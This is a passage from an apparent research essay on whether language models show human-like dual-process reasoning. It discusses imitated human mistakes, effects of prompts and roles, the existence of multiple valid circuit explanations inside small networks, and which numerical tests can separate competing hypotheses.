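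The account also covers cases where thinking harder makes people more biased. In one experiment, participants read a table of invented results, where the obvious reading was wrong and the correct one required comparing ratios. When the table was about gun control, people who were good with numbers could use their skill to explain away a result that contradicted their politics. If a person's identity influences each step of the reasoning, a longer sequence can be biased at more points. But Evans's heuristic-analytic theory can explain this in a similar way, since it allows analytic reasoning to defend a first impression.

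The account's main weakness is that it is too flexible. A longer sequence may correct an answer or entrench it, and the account fits either result unless it can predict which will happen. It also assumes that people work like language models, so its success with human data would be weak evidence about how language models work. And a single network can still contain separable processes. Russin and colleagues trained small transformers and could disable either of the two routes within each one.

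### Imitated mistakes and changing roles

Language models learn from text that people wrote, including people's mistakes, psychologists' puzzles and textbook explanations. A human-like answer may therefore be copied from a human one. A model that answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem could be using a shortcut for subtraction or repeating a familiar reply. When a model states a rule before choosing an answer, it could be following the usual layout of a worked solution.

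Explanations that language models copy from people may be no more accurate than the originals. In people whose brain hemispheres can't communicate, the right hemisphere may start an action and the left immediately produce a plausible but invented reason for it. *A Theory of Appropriateness* treats this as completing a pattern from an action to a reason. Human text contains many explanations by people who didn't know what had caused their choices, and a model trained to predict such text can learn to write similar explanations without learning anything about its own choices.

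However, imitation can't explain everything. The small transformers learned from sequences of symbols and never saw human text, yet they showed both effects of distance and often favoured a familiar order over the statements they were given. A conflict between memory and new information can evidently arise without a human bias to copy. To reduce the chance of imitation in a full language model, researchers can use questions that nobody has written about. The car-wash question was probably suitable in February 2026, but less so once people began discussing it online. Even if researchers found that a model learned an error from people, that wouldn't show how the model produces it.

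Results also depend on the prompt. People's reasoning habits are fairly stable, but a language model may behave like a careful engineer or a hurried shopper, depending on the role the prompt suggests. Suppose a prompt that describes a careful planner raises the rule's weight in the invented program from 2 to 4, which reduces heuristic answers from 73% to 27%. The average of 50% describes the results of neither prompt. Asking whether a model has a knowing-doing gap therefore makes little sense without specifying the prompts. Camassa and Shiller found a real example in Claude Opus 4.6, which followed an instruction far more often for one sentence than for its opposite.

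The network's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, so an experimenter can measure how the answers vary over a defined range of prompts and check whether the same components contribute to the answers throughout that range.

### Several explanations inside the same network

Looking inside a model doesn't remove the original difficulty, because several internal explanations can fit the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The two methods always give the same result, although their steps differ.

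The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly on their own, and an average of about 536 ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical steps. They also started with two methods for computing XOR and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. Neurons matched a step if changing them affected the output in the same way as changing the step. Both methods matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map their steps onto the network.

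Wider networks made the problem worse. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

These networks are tiny and perform trivial tasks, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why it would. The problem may be less severe in language models, because networks that had to compute several functions, up to four, had fewer explanations, and language models have to compute many. But in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros and ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

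Preferring the simplest explanation still leaves more than one, but researchers could eliminate some with stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and to justify leaving out any part. The count of incompatible explanations also overstates how much they disagree, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same method in different neurons.

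In real language models, whether two processes look separate can depend on the size of the components studied. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components stay much the same across examples of a task but overlap heavily with the circuits for other tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples. A researcher studying large components could therefore find that a rule and a shortcut share most of their components, while one studying neurons finds that they use different ones, and both could be right about the same model. Researchers can also describe a network without using circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers in the 1990s described an older type of network as a machine that moves between a few states.

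A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control what the network does. This reply suits hypothesis (a), which predicts the effect of weakening one process. Russin and colleagues didn't need to find the only correct circuit to show that erasing the familiar order left reasoning intact.

### What answers alone can rule out

A model's answers can still count against a hypothesis that makes a numerical prediction. In the two-weight example, an experimenter could test the cue and the rule separately. The model would give the heuristic answer 95% of the time when only the cue is present, and the right answer 88% of the time when only the rule applies. If the process is additive, the model should give the heuristic answer on 73% of conflict items. If the rule plays no part, as in hypothesis (c), the figure should stay near 95%. Under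 gating, it should fall to about 11%, because the model would follow the cue only when it got the rule wrong. A result near 73% would count against (c) and gating, but it would fit (b) and the parallel version of (a) equally well.

Li and colleagues' distance sweeps are roughly this kind of test, and their results count against gating for immediate answers. But the method assumes that each weight stays the same when cue and rule appear together, which wasn't true of Qwen3-8B. A failed prediction might therefore mean only that the weights interact.

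For many practical purposes, the process doesn't matter. Someone who wants to know whether an assistant will overlook a hidden requirement needs its error rates on matched questions, with and without the requirement, under the prompts people will use. If (b) and the parallel version of (a) predict the same rates, that person doesn't need to choose between them. The choice matters when someone wants to repair the model, because disabling a separate heuristic process could leave the rule untouched, whereas editing a shared total might also damage answers that were already right.
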